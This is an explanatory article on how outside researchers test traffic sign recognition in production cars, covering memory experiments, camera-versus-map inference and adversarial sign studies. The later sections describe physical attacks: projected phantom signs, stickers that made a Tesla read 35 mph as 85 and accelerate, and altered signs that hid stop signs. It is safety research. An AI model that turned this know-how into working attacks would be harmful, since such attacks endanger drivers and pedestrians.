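# Testing traffic sign recognition in production cars from the outside

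## How a car reads traffic signs and what an outsider can observe

A car's traffic sign recognition (TSR) system detects road signs with a camera, classifies them and passes the result to the driver or to speed control. As Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*, the camera usually sits behind the windscreen near the interior mirror, and the result appears on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display. TSR is now common. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 used windscreen cameras for TSR. In the European Union, TSR also supports intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which is mandatory in new cars there and which determines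 the speed limit and warns the driver or limits the speed.

The sign recognition software is closed, so a researcher who does not work for the carmaker or its supplier learns about it mainly by driving the car past signs and noting what happens. The car processes the image of a sign in several steps before displaying the result on the dashboard, and each step can fail independently.

### One sign, from the camera to the dashboard

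The steps that any particular production car uses to read a sign are not public, and their order may differ between makes, but research published by suppliers gives a fair picture of the process. A detailed recent account comes from engineers at Qualcomm, a chip and software company. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, so its error figures do not apply to a car that has only a camera.

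The camera produces a stream of still images, or frames. At a distance of 200 m, a sign may cover as little as 10 by 10 pixels. It grows in the image during the nine seconds the car in the example takes to cover that distance. Heavy rain, snow, fog, direct sunlight, oncoming headlights, a dirty or fogged windscreen, and a vehicle close ahead can all interfere with the camera's view, according to the *Speed Assist* page of Tesla's owner's manual. If the number isn't visible in any frame, later steps can't read it from the images.

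Next, a detector draws boxes around the regions of each frame that probably hold a sign. One-stage detectors do this in a single pass and are fast, while two-stage detectors first propose regions and then examine them, and have a reputation for accuracy. Either kind can miss a sign or draw a box around something else. On recordings chosen for their difficulty, Lazar and colleagues' detector found 73% of the labelled signs (its recall), and 66% of its boxes held a real sign (its precision).

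Classification turns the contents of a box into a label, such as "speed limit 50", with a score for each possible label. Detection and classification are logically separate steps, but some networks, such as the one in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026), do both at once. The typical classification error is confusing similar signs, such as reading a 50 as a 60. Damage, dirt or motion blur makes this more likely. Qualcomm's pipeline has an additional classifier that sorts signs into readable, unreadable and seen from the back.

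The system then combines the results of successive frames. A tracker receives the boxes from each frame, links those that belong to the same physical sign, and passes on one result for that sign. Trackers that assume constant speed across the image tend to lose a roadside sign, because it moves slowly while it is far away, then grows and moves quickly to the side in the last few metres. When Lazar and colleagues added two standard trackers to their detector, precision rose to 0.70 and 0.72 because boxes that appeared only briefly dropped out, but recall fell to 0.68 and 0.69. Their own tracker, which also models acceleration and the change in acceleration, reached a recall of 0.74 at a precision of 0.71. A tracker can therefore discard a real sign that was in view only briefly, and it can also prolong a false detection by filling in the gaps. Some production cars also keep a detected sign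 in memory until they pass it, which is called spatial memorisation.

Lazar and colleagues report that the whole pipeline missed 0.49% of manually labelled signs over 221,068 recorded sequences. These sequences are not the difficult recordings behind the 73% figure, so tracking alone does not explain the difference. Both figures are a company's results on its own data, but they show how much a detector's error rate can differ from that of the whole system.

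The speed limit on the dashboard often depends on a map as well as the camera. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, lets a system obtain the limit from road signs, infrastructure signals, electronic map data or a mixture of these. At this step the system uses the camera's result, the car's satellite position and the limit stored for that stretch of road to choose one candidate limit to pass on. The stored limit may be out of date. The position may also be wrong, and an older edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* warns that the car can pick up the limit of a road directly alongside. An outsider does not know the rule the system uses to choose between the camera and the map when they disagree.

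The map may be built from what other cars' cameras recorded, so if one car misclassifies a sign, the error can in principle end up in the map another car uses. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) simulates a map of this kind, giving each passing car a set chance of missing a sign and a set chance of recording it as the wrong type.

The last step is to decide whether the limit applies to this car. Under the EU rules, a sign counts if it is valid for the vehicle's category and for at least one lane of its carriageway. Qualcomm's pipeline removes signs that are outside the drivable area, more than 100 m away or facing the other way. A further classifier then judges whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, concerns the car's own path. The system can correctly read a 50 sign on an exit road, a 50 for lorries only or a 50 with a "when wet" plate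 and still produce a wrong result at this step. The output is the perceived speed limit, which the display and any warning depend on.

Finally, the car shows the limit and may act on it. The European Commission requires a display in the driver's direct field of view, with a question mark next to any limit that the system merely assumes. If the display also shows the limit while the car is driving below it, a discreet sound must mark each change, though the driver may be able to switch this sound off. Above the limit, the car either warns the driver or restrains its own speed. The warning may be a flashing symbol with a sound, a flashing symbol with a vibrating or stiffening accelerator pedal, or a stiffening pedal alone. Speed control has to begin within 1.5 seconds, mostly by cutting engine power, and the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder. Some cars can also use the limit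 for cruise control. Tesla's *Speed Assist* describes how a driver can tap the sign on the screen to set the cruising speed to the detected limit. Even a correct limit can appear too late to be useful.

### What a trained classifier is, and why nobody can list its failures

A trained classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories by a rule learned from examples. Its developers collect images of signs and label each with the correct category. A training program runs an image through a long formula with a very large number of adjustable values, compares the output with the label, and changes the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The developers then fix the values and install the finished formula in the car. To recognize signs, the program needs training images labeled with where the sign is and which sign it is. *Traffic Sign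 Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* gets these labels from two public German collections, one of street scenes with sign locations marked and one of close-ups sorted by sign type.

With hand-written rules, an engineer could look up the condition for recognising a 50 sign and work out when it would fail. A trained classifier has no such condition to look up, so the only general way to find out what it does with an image is to run it, and there are too many possible images to try them all. A colour picture of just 10 by 10 pixels has 300 values, each usually with 256 levels, which makes about 10 to the power of 722 different pictures. Nearly all of them are noise, but even the pictures that a person would accept as a 50 sign, in every light and at every angle and state of wear, are far too many to try. Qualcomm's collection of 142 million labelled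 objects is very large for the field but covers only a tiny fraction of them.

A maker can estimate how often the classifier fails on images like those it has collected, but the rate may differ on other kinds of images. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on a public collection from 14 European countries, where it scored 0.55 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. On Qualcomm's recordings from more than 60 countries, made with the same sensor arrangement, the score fell to 0.38. Training on the new data raised it to 0.65. The engineers learned of the drop only by running the detector on the new recordings.

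Companies say much the same. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver assistance technology, names four weaknesses of learning-based systems: a lack of abstraction; learning from data that are common but incorrect; the long tail of rare cases, which developers have to find and fix one by one; and shortcut learning, where a network relies on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Mobileye also claims that its design, with several overlapping subsystems, avoids much of the trouble, but this is a description for investors, not a test result. Tesla warns that its list of unfavourable conditions for *Speed Assist* is not exhaustive and that the function may fail in many other situations.

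### Who supplies the cameras

Carmakers often use perception software written by another firm. Mobileye reports that its driver assistance products are in more than 230 million vehicles and that it works with over 50 carmakers. It sells mainly through large parts makers such as Aptiv, Magna, Valeo, ZF and Mobis, which build its chip and software into a unit for the car. Its basic package includes a speed limit indicator. In its 2025 results, Mobileye announced follow-on orders for that package from all ten of its largest customers, and two new carmakers as customers. Qualcomm's research group also works on traffic sign recognition.

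Several brands share a supplier's core technology, but they may not share one sign classifier. On its newer chips, Mobileye offers carmakers a platform on which they can adapt the driving experience, for example how the car responds in a given situation, while the perception underneath remains Mobileye's. But several generations of the chip are on the road, software changes over time, and a carmaker may add its own map or display rules. Some cars of different brands probably run the same sign classifier or closely related ones, but this can't be assumed of any given pair. A tester who finds two brands failing on the same sign may therefore be counting one fault twice, and a result from one car may not hold for another with the same supplier.

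### What an outsider can record

| What the tester records | What it reflects | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit symbol | The perceived speed limit | Sign, map or both may have supplied it |
| Question mark or other special symbol | An assumed limit, or a system that is unavailable | The reason does not appear |
| Sound at a change of limit | A change in the perceived limit | The driver may have switched it off |
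| Moment of display | When the system released the result | Detection may have come much earlier |
| Speeding warning | Speed above the perceived limit | It also depends on how far above, and for how long |
| Braking or change of speed | Speed control or cruise control at work | Traffic ahead can cause the same response |
| Sign drawn on the screen | A detected sign, in some cars before they reach it | The drawing may persist after the view has gone |

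In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, all three cars that showed speed limits displayed the new limit only when the body of the car was halfway past the sign. This timing suits the driver, since the new limit begins at the sign, but it hides how early the classifier recognized the sign. Under the EU rules, the audible warning comes after six seconds at a constant speed just over the limit and after three seconds at 130% of it, so a car that stays silent while briefly speeding may still have recognized the sign. According to Tesla's *Intelligent Speed Assist*, a driver can also mute the chime for the rest of a drive by pressing the sign on the screen. According to the older Tesla manual, the screen may show no limit when the car is unsure of it, for instance because a long time has passed since the last sign, so an empty display can have more than one cause.

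A tester cannot see the results for single frames or their scores. The car shows the same symbol whether the classifier recognised a sign by a wide margin or only barely, but the classifier might fail to recognise the barely recognised sign the next day in slightly different light. The tester also cannot see the training data, and so cannot tell whether the developers had collected thousands of examples of the kind of sign that the car failed to recognise, or none.

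A car's software and data can also change between two test drives without the tester seeing it. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of the European body that awards safety ratings to new cars, gives points to cars that receive speed limit data continuously while driving, and fewer points for wireless updates at least every quarter. The same car may therefore show a different limit on the same road a week later, although no sign has moved. EU rules help a little by requiring that the version of any electronic data an ISA system uses, such as a map, be easy to check, and a careful tester writes down that version.

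### One wrong number, four possible causes

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published results from drives with three cars on public roads. All three displayed speed limits that do not exist in British law, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, according to *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026). A reading of 10 on a 40 mph road could have several causes. The detector may have drawn its box around something that is not a road sign, such as a round sticker on the back of a lorry. The classifier may have misread a worn 40 as a 10. The map may contain a wrong entry, or the satellite positioning may have placed the car on a private service road next to the real one. Or every step may have worked except the last, in which the system should have ignored a genuine 10 sign at a car park entrance because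 it does not apply to the road.

A photograph of the dashboard is consistent with all four explanations. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Thatcham named camera recognition, map data and the fusion of the two as areas for improvement. In Awan's report, Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani proposed that systems should filter out any value that a country's law does not recognise. Such a filter would work whatever the cause, and it would have suppressed the 10, but it would not catch a 30 displayed on a 40 mph road. Errors that pass the filter matter because a wrong limit that reaches adaptive cruise control can make the car brake or accelerate without reason.

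### Three levels of access

How much a tester can learn about the wrong 10 depends on what the tester has access to. A tester who can observe only the car's behaviour controls or notes what is in front of the car and records the items in the table. This black-box test can establish that the error occurs, where, and how often on repeated drives, and well-chosen conditions can make some causes less likely. It needs permission only from the car's owner and, where the tester sets up signs, the owner of the site. Nearly all independent work on production cars uses black-box tests.

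With behaviour plus logs, the tester also receives records from inside the car: the boxes and labels for each frame, their scores, the limit from the map, and the source that the system finally chose. The wrong 10 is then almost trivial to trace, since the log shows the step at which the number first appeared. Logs still cover only the drives that took place. Under European law, the technical service, the body that carries out approval tests, receives less than this. The European Commission requires the manufacturer to hand over a description of the basic design, the sensors and the map sources, along with evidence of its own checks, but this doesn't include a record of the system's decisions. Euro NCAP also receives a dossier from the manufacturer.

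With full access to the model, a tester could run the classifier outside the car on as many images as a computer can process, read every score, and search systematically for small changes to a sign that alter the label. Access to the training data would explain some of the failures. Outsiders have neither for the cars on sale, and it is unclear whether every carmaker does. Mobileye calls its platform a middle ground between a closed and an open system, in which carmakers shape the car's behaviour while sensing and perception stay fixed. A regulator who wanted the classifier might therefore have to ask the supplier, which is not named on the car, rather than the carmaker.

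## Inferring the design from what the dashboard shows

A tester without logs can infer something about a TSR system's design by arranging a drive in which different designs would produce different displays. Wang and colleagues did this after finding that altered signs misled production cars far less often than earlier studies suggested. To find out why, they tested how long a car retains a detected sign after the sign is out of view.

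### The memory experiment

The researchers tested four cars of model years 2023 and 2024, each from a different brand, on the roof of a parking structure. Under an agreement with the makers, they do not reveal which car is which and call them C1 to C4. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both.

With the car stationary, the researchers displayed a sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove the car past the empty spot. They ran each combination of display time and waiting time three times. In one run in the conference slides of Wang and colleagues, a stop sign is visible for one second and then disappears, and the car stays still for a minute before it moves.

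The test for whether a car remembered a sign depended on the type of sign. A stop sign matters to the driver before the car reaches it, so the researchers checked whether the stop symbol stayed on the display during the wait and went out when the car passed the spot. A speed limit applies from the sign onwards, so they checked whether the new limit appeared once the car had passed the place where the sign was no longer visible.

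C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit in every run, and C2 retained both kinds of sign for up to 60 seconds. A one-second view of the sign was enough. C1 did not retain the stop sign in any of its 18 runs. The type of sign does not explain the difference, because C2 retained stop signs.

An ordinary object tracker typically bridges a gap of at most about 3 seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. Three of the four cars bridged gaps at least 20 times as long. The researchers conclude that this spatial memorisation lasts until the car passes the sign, however long that takes.

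The words "however long" go somewhat beyond the data, because a car that deleted every sign after two minutes would have passed all the runs. The researchers also tested no wait between 3 and 20 seconds, so C1 may delete a sign at once or after 15 seconds, and only immediate deletion would be typical of a simple tracker. The cars stood still throughout the wait, so a timer that runs only while the wheels turn would have looked like a permanent memory. Longer waits, shorter waits for C1, and a wait spent creeping towards the sign would test these possibilities with little extra work.

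It is also unclear how many separate designs the three cars represent. The cars are anonymous, so nobody outside the team can check whether any of them share a supplier.

### Why the new limit appears at the sign

In ordinary drives, too, C2, C3 and C4 displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign. Wang and colleagues point out that a driver who saw a higher limit earlier might speed up too soon. The timing suggests that the system determines where the sign is, but is weak evidence on its own.

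A roadside sign leaves the camera's view a few metres before the car reaches it. Software that waited two seconds after the sign left view might therefore display the limit at about the right place, if the car always drove at the same speed. The researchers kept to 5 mph, the maximum on the roof, and a car at that speed covers about 4.5 m in two seconds. At 30 mph it covers about 27 m, so the limit would appear well beyond the sign. Repeating the drives at several speeds would reveal such a delay.

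The memory experiment already counts against a two-second delay. The sign was out of sight for a minute, so the delay would have run out while the car was still parked. Wang and colleagues report instead that the cars held the sign until they passed the spot. Together, the two observations are good evidence that something in these systems depends on position or distance, but they do not identify what it is.

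### Designs that would behave the same way

At least three designs fit what the researchers saw. The first is a tracker that stores each sign's position relative to the car. It updates that position from wheel movement while the camera detects nothing, and deletes the sign only when the car has passed it. In the second design, the car records the sign at fixed coordinates in a small map of its surroundings and consults this map as it drives. In the third, the recogniser estimates that the sign is, for example, 40 m away, and the display software counts down 40 m of driving before showing the limit, so the car doesn't need to store the sign's position.

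*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a sign recogniser for small in-car computers in which one module steadies the output in three ways: a memory of earlier results, a vote among them, and hysteresis, which locks a result once the system has accepted it. The researchers could switch off each part and measure what it contributed. Someone watching a dashboard cannot do that, so they cannot tell whether a symbol that stays on after the sign has gone is due to the memory, the lock or both.

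Further drives could distinguish between some of the designs. The following table lists proposed runs, not reported experiments. Each begins like the original run, with the car stationary and a sign briefly in view, then gone. They should be done on a closed site.

| Proposed run | Tracker with relative position | Small local map | Distance countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off before the sign and drive on | No new limit | No new limit | New limit appears anyway |
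| Reverse 20 m, then drive forward | New limit at the spot | New limit at the spot | New limit up to 40 m too early |
| Show a second limit further on, hide both, drive past both spots | Each limit at its own spot | Each limit at its own spot | Only one limit, if the software can hold only one |
| Pass the spot of a stop sign, circle back and approach it again | No symbol the second time | Symbol appears again | No symbol the second time |

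The 40 m figure assumes that reversing reduces the countdown just as driving forward does. The car uses up 20 m of the count moving away from the sign and another 20 m returning to its starting point. A countdown that subtracts the reversed distance would behave like the tracker in this run, so the tester would need the first run to tell them apart. The last run uses a stop sign because its symbol goes out after the car has passed. A speed limit would still be on the display from the first pass, so the tester couldn't see it appear again.

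Wang and colleagues leave open whether a later reading replaces an earlier one if the car sees a 25 and then a 35 at the same spot. A variant of the run with two signs would answer this. If the later reading does replace the earlier one, an early error is harmless as long as the car gets a clear view of the sign before reaching it. Otherwise, the result depends on how the system read the sign at long range, where its image is smallest.

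A local map that deletes each sign as soon as the car has passed it would match the tracker in every row of the table, and no drive could distinguish the two. A tester could still predict what the car will display without knowing which design it uses, but the difference would matter to an engineer repairing a fault or a regulator who wanted to know where to look for one.

### Separating the camera from the map

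A tester can use a similar approach to determine whether a displayed limit came from the camera or from a stored map. This requires situations in which the two sources disagree, and three are useful: a new sign on a stretch with no limit in the map, a covered sign whose limit is in the map, and a visible sign that contradicts the map. A stretch with neither a sign nor a stored limit serves as a control.

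| Situation | Camera only | Map only | Camera and map combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sign, no limit in the map | Limit on the sign | Previous limit or none | Limit on the sign, unless the map has to confirm it |
| Covered sign, limit in the map | Previous limit or none | Limit in the map | Limit in the map, unless the camera has to confirm it |
| Visible sign, different limit in the map | Limit on the sign | Limit in the map | Either, depending on the system's rule |
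| No sign, no limit in the map | Previous limit or none | Previous limit or none | Previous limit or none |

No single row is enough to identify the design. A combined system that favours the camera looks like a camera-only system whenever a sign is visible, so only the covered sign reveals its use of the map. One that favours the map looks like a map-only system until it reaches a new sign on an unmapped stretch. A car that displays the right limit in both of these rows must be using both sources. The contradicting sign shows which source prevails. In a Belgian test, for example, a Tesla recognised a 30 sign but displayed 50. It helps to test both a small and a large contradiction, because a system may accept a camera reading close to the stored limit but reject one far from it.

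The run with the sign covered should come first, in a car that has never driven the road. The tester usually cannot read the car's map, but a change of limit at a covered sign can only come from stored data, so this run shows what the map contains. If the car has already passed the uncovered sign, it may have stored the limit, and the tester would mistake that record for a supplied map. All runs should take place within a short time, because some cars receive new speed limit data while driving.

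Covering a sign on a public road requires the road authority's consent. Testers can instead use road works, where crews often cover the permanent signs and put up temporary ones, or a street whose limit has just changed. These cases are less controlled, so the tester needs to check whether the car could have read the same number from another sign nearby.

### Map influence on the rooftop tests

Wang and colleagues argue that maps are unlikely to have influenced their results. They had put up the signs temporarily on the roof of a parking structure, so no existing map could contain them. They also searched the websites and manuals of the 13 brands for which they had found evidence of camera-based TSR. For 12 of these, including all the brands they tested, they found no mention of any source of sign information other than the camera.

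The rooftop test corresponds to the first row of the table, a new sign on an unmapped stretch. C2, C3 and C4 displayed the limit there, which rules out a map-only system. But a combined system would have displayed it too, so the result cannot establish that the cars rely on the camera alone.

The 25 mph limit on the dashboard probably came from the researchers' sign rather than a map, since it repeatedly appeared when the car was halfway past the sign. A map could in principle have supplied the same number, because 25 mph is a common limit on American residential streets and satellite positioning may not distinguish a car on a roof from one on the street beside the building. Driving across the roof with no sign, or with a sign showing an unusual value, would show whether the limit came from a map.

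The roof rules out a map that existed before the tests, but not one that the car made during them. The cars passed the same spot many times, and one of the three designs described above stores signs at fixed coordinates. If a car kept such a record between drives, it could have displayed a limit in a later run because of an earlier one. This would affect both the memory runs and the tests with altered signs. A final pass with no sign would have detected it.

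The argument from the manuals is much weaker, because manuals explain how to use a function and need not list its data sources. The four came from a group of five cars that includes the Tesla Model 3. The older manual for that car warns that it may pick up the limit of a neighbouring road, and a stored limit explains this mistake at least as well as a misread sign does. Wang and colleagues leave the question open and suggest further work on the influence of combined sources.

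### What researchers learned from projected signs

From 2019, a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tried to infer the properties of commercial systems by showing them projected signs. The projector let them change one property of a sign at a time and control how long it was visible. They first tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit with a camera behind the windscreen and a small separate display. Both this unit and the Teslas they tested next have newer successors, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning still applies.

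In the basic setup of *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected signs onto a white screen from 2.5 m away and drove a Renault Captur carrying the unit straight at the screen at about 25 km/h. The unit ignored signs less than 16 cm across and detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 m away. It accepted every colour scheme they tried, including black and white, but rejected speed limits in all seven wrong outlines, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. They made 20 drives for every hour of the day, and the projections worked at all hours but best in the evening and at night, which may reflect the projector's strength more than any property of the unit.

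The researchers also projected 21 numbers, most of which do not occur on real speed limit signs. The unit displayed nothing for 15 of them. It showed 5 for 5, 60 for 69, 70 for 71, 80 for 88, and 110 for both 180 and 190. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the system classifies incorrect limits as similar real ones instead of ignoring them, but it did so for only a minority of the numbers they tried.

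The pattern of results fits a classifier that picks the most similar entry from a fixed list of permitted limits, or rejects the sign if none is similar enough. A unit that read the digits one by one and displayed the result would have shown 69 as 69. If it also rounded down to the nearest ten, it should have shown 43 as 40, and should not have shown 180 as 110. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) later reported that the same unit recognises 30 km/h signs but not 35, which also supports the fixed list. However, a digit reader followed by a filter could behave in nearly the same way.

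In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues reported that the unit displayed a sign projected for 100 milliseconds, but not one projected for less time. They suspected that the camera's frame rate set this limit. But the limit could also arise if the recogniser examines only some of the frames, or if it needs several detections in a row before it accepts a sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* treats the interval between examined frames as a separate setting, and its recogniser became substantially less accurate when it skipped more than four frames out of five.

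Suppose one unit examines 10 frames a second and needs one detection, while another examines 30 and needs three in a row. Both would reliably respond to a sign that is visible for 100 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds, the first would respond about half the time, depending on when the sign appeared, and the second would never respond, because it would examine at most two frames. The share of successes at each exposure time is therefore more useful than just the shortest exposure that reliably gets a response.

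The group made a measurement of this kind on a Tesla Model X. They projected stop signs onto a screen 2 m in front of the car for between 41 milliseconds (one projector frame) and one second, and varied when the sign appeared. The car recognised every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. In 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reported that a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the road for a stop sign that appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital screen. The figures are compatible if 125 milliseconds is sometimes enough and 416 always is. They also suggest that some cars may need much less than the one-second view in the memory experiment to store a sign, although a Tesla figure from 2020 does not establish the minimum for C2, C3 or C4.

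The study tested two generations of Tesla's computer, Hardware 2.5 and Hardware 3, and the Mobileye unit, and all of them accepted flat images as real objects. A Tesla even braked for a projected pedestrian, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected anything there. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla had a "better safe than sorry" policy of reacting to what the camera sees even if no other sensor confirms it. The car would behave the same way if its software never used the other sensors to check such objects. The researchers also built a program that judged the light, context, surface and depth of a detected object from the camera image alone. It separated projections from real objects almost without error on their data, so the image contained the necessary information and the commercial systems did not use it effectively.

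The 2022 experiments show most clearly why a shared behaviour does not identify a design. When Nassi and colleagues projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, the Mobileye unit displayed them as road signs. It also displayed a limit of 50 while following a car with a printed lottery advertisement, because one of the winning numbers was 50. The researchers concluded that the unit ignores colour and context. But they had first observed similar behaviour in publicly available detectors. One accepted a grey image of a traffic sign, and another marked people in a bus advertisement as pedestrians. The Mobileye unit may have resembled these networks internally, or it may have used a different method that also gave little weight to colour and surroundings.

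### How little information a dashboard carries

Researchers have developed methods for inferring a hidden model's design, such as the type of network or the number of layers, from its outputs. One approach is to train many models of known design, record their outputs on the same inputs, and train another program to predict the design from the outputs. The researchers then apply that program to the hidden model's outputs. This works best when the model returns a score for every category, since two networks that give the same top label often rank the other labels differently.

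A dashboard provides far less information than a classifier's raw output. If a classifier distinguishes 50 types of sign and reports an independent score for each to three decimal places, its output for one image can carry up to about 500 bits. Observing whether a dashboard shows the expected sign provides at most one bit. In the altered-sign tests of Wang and colleagues, three drives past each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car and produced at most 42 bits. In two hours, a researcher with direct access to a model could send it many thousands of images.

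The tester also has less control over the input. Inference methods depend on giving every model exactly the same image, but a sign on a roof looks slightly different on every pass because the sun moves and the car takes a different line. Wang and colleagues ran only three repetitions, partly because they estimated that 30 would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

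The steps between the classifier and the display can also hide a change in the classifier's output or introduce a change themselves. A car with spatial memorisation may misread a sign in most frames and still display the right limit, because one second of correct readings is enough. Its dashboard would look the same if the classifier had never failed.

According to Wang and colleagues, no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering commercial TSR systems. Researchers studying how the classifier itself responds to a changed sign therefore usually work on a surrogate, a public recognition model that stands in for the unknown one. They then test the sign on the car to see whether the result carries over.

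## Altered signs tested on production cars

In a transfer test, researchers use a surrogate model to design an altered sign, then drive a car past the sign. The surrogate's parameters are public, so a program can calculate how each small change to a picture of a sign affects the surrogate's scores. The program adjusts the alteration until the surrogate fails at many simulated distances, angles and light levels. Outsiders cannot make this calculation for the car's classifier, so they depend on the two networks sharing some weaknesses.

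Most trials on cars involve either a hiding attack, which keeps the car from detecting a real sign, or an appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that is not there. A few test whether the car can be made to read one sign as another.

### From research models to single cars

In early work, Eykholt and colleagues developed a method for designing alterations that keep working under different physical conditions, and used it to make a research model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). They extended the method to detectors in 2018, and in 2019 Zhao and colleagues published hiding and appearing attacks on the YOLO v3 detector. Both groups showed that their alterations could also mislead research models other than the ones used to design them. Neither group tested a production car,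 according to Wang and colleagues.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International's automotive security unit reported what they believed to be the first success on a production car, which they did not name. Because they expected fewer than 5% of their alterations to transfer, they screened about 1,500 altered speed limit signs before printing any. They displayed the signs on a television screen, photographed them from several positions and ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to design the alterations. About 100 signs misled that classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. They chose the final signs from these by hand.

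On a test track in the Negev desert, Morgulis and colleagues drove several laps past a mixture of altered and unaltered signs at 30 to 70 km/h, and recorded the recognition system's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the printed signs misled the car, and they did so in almost every lap. These signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so the rate for the original 1,500 would probably have been much lower. The rate also depends on the scoring. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a successful attack. They counted no reaction as a failed attack, because they considered ignoring an altered sign a valid response. In a test of attacks meant to hide signs from the system, no reaction would count as a success.

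*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee, describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with the older Mobileye EyeQ3 camera system. The camera read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. McAfee reports that the result was highly reproducible and gives the number of tests in a separate test matrix. In a demonstration, the cruise control adopted the false limit and began to accelerate, and the testers braked well before the car reached 85. The acceleration seemed to occur only when the driver first engaged cruise control with a double tap of the lever. The title of MIT Technology Review's article, *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, describes a larger increase in speed than the demonstration showed. In Fortune (2020), McAfee's Steve Povolny called it "quite improbable" that attackers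 would use the method before cars are truly autonomous.

McAfee's researchers started with an alteration designed on a surrogate network and simplified it step by step, and the camera kept misreading the sign. The surrogate contributed so little to the final version that its success is weak evidence that the surrogate and the camera's network are similar. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration.

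Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a new 2021 car, also unnamed, that could read only speed limits. It displayed 40 after passing an unaltered 40 sign. They then tried two alterations, one designed to hide the sign and one designed to produce any wrong label, and the car did not display 40 with either. Wang and colleagues confirmed with them that they drove past each altered sign once. The hiding alteration may have hidden the sign, or it may have caused a wrong label that the car did not show. In a separate road test with a research detector, the hiding alteration worked in 96% of 824 frames, but successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so they are not equivalent to 824 drives.

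In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) tested an appearing attack on a Tesla Model 3. They used a text-to-image model to generate pictures from written descriptions, then printed the pictures. The car detected 73% of the prints as stop signs.

| Trial | Car | Drives | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgulis and colleagues | Unnamed | Several laps | Wrong limit, or system frozen | About 40% of the printed signs |
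| McAfee | Tesla Model S and Model X, both 2016 | Repeated, with details in a test matrix | Wrong limit | 35 mph read as 85 |
| Jia and colleagues | Unnamed, 2021 | One per alteration | Correct limit not displayed | Both alterations |
| Sato and colleagues | Tesla Model 3 | One per image | Stop sign detected | 73% of the images |

These trials show that production systems can fail on altered signs, but not how common such failures are, because the researchers tested only one car or two closely related ones in each trial and measured success differently from trial to trial.

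### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether the published attacks work on production cars in general. They focused on hiding attacks and chose the three methods that had already hidden real, printed signs from models other than the surrogate: those of Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022).

They applied each method to two surrogates, the one-stage detector YOLO v5 and the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, and to two American signs, the stop sign and the 25 mph speed limit. This produced 12 altered signs, and they added an unaltered sign of each type. The cars were C1 to C4 from the memory experiment, which have five recognition functions between them, two for stop signs and three for speed limits. They tested each function on six altered signs, which gives the 30 combinations.

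For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. They tested only on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to check that the brightness stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. A hiding attack counted as successful if the car did not display the stop symbol before passing a stop sign, or the speed limit when passing a speed limit sign.

The cars recognised the unaltered signs in all 15 drives. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also recognised the altered sign every time. In each of the other two, C2 missed the altered stop sign in all three drives. One of these combinations used Eykholt and colleagues' method with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used Zhao and colleagues' method with YOLO v5. Neither method worked on C2 with the other surrogate.

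Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported that their alterations transferred to other research models at rates of 18.9% (Eykholt and colleagues), 46.1% (Zhao and colleagues) and 89.8% (Jia and colleagues), an average of 51.6%. These rates did not predict which methods would work on the cars. The method from Eykholt and colleagues succeeded once despite having the lowest rate. The method from Jia and colleagues had the highest rate and was the only one of the three with a reported success on a production car, but it did not succeed in any of these tests.

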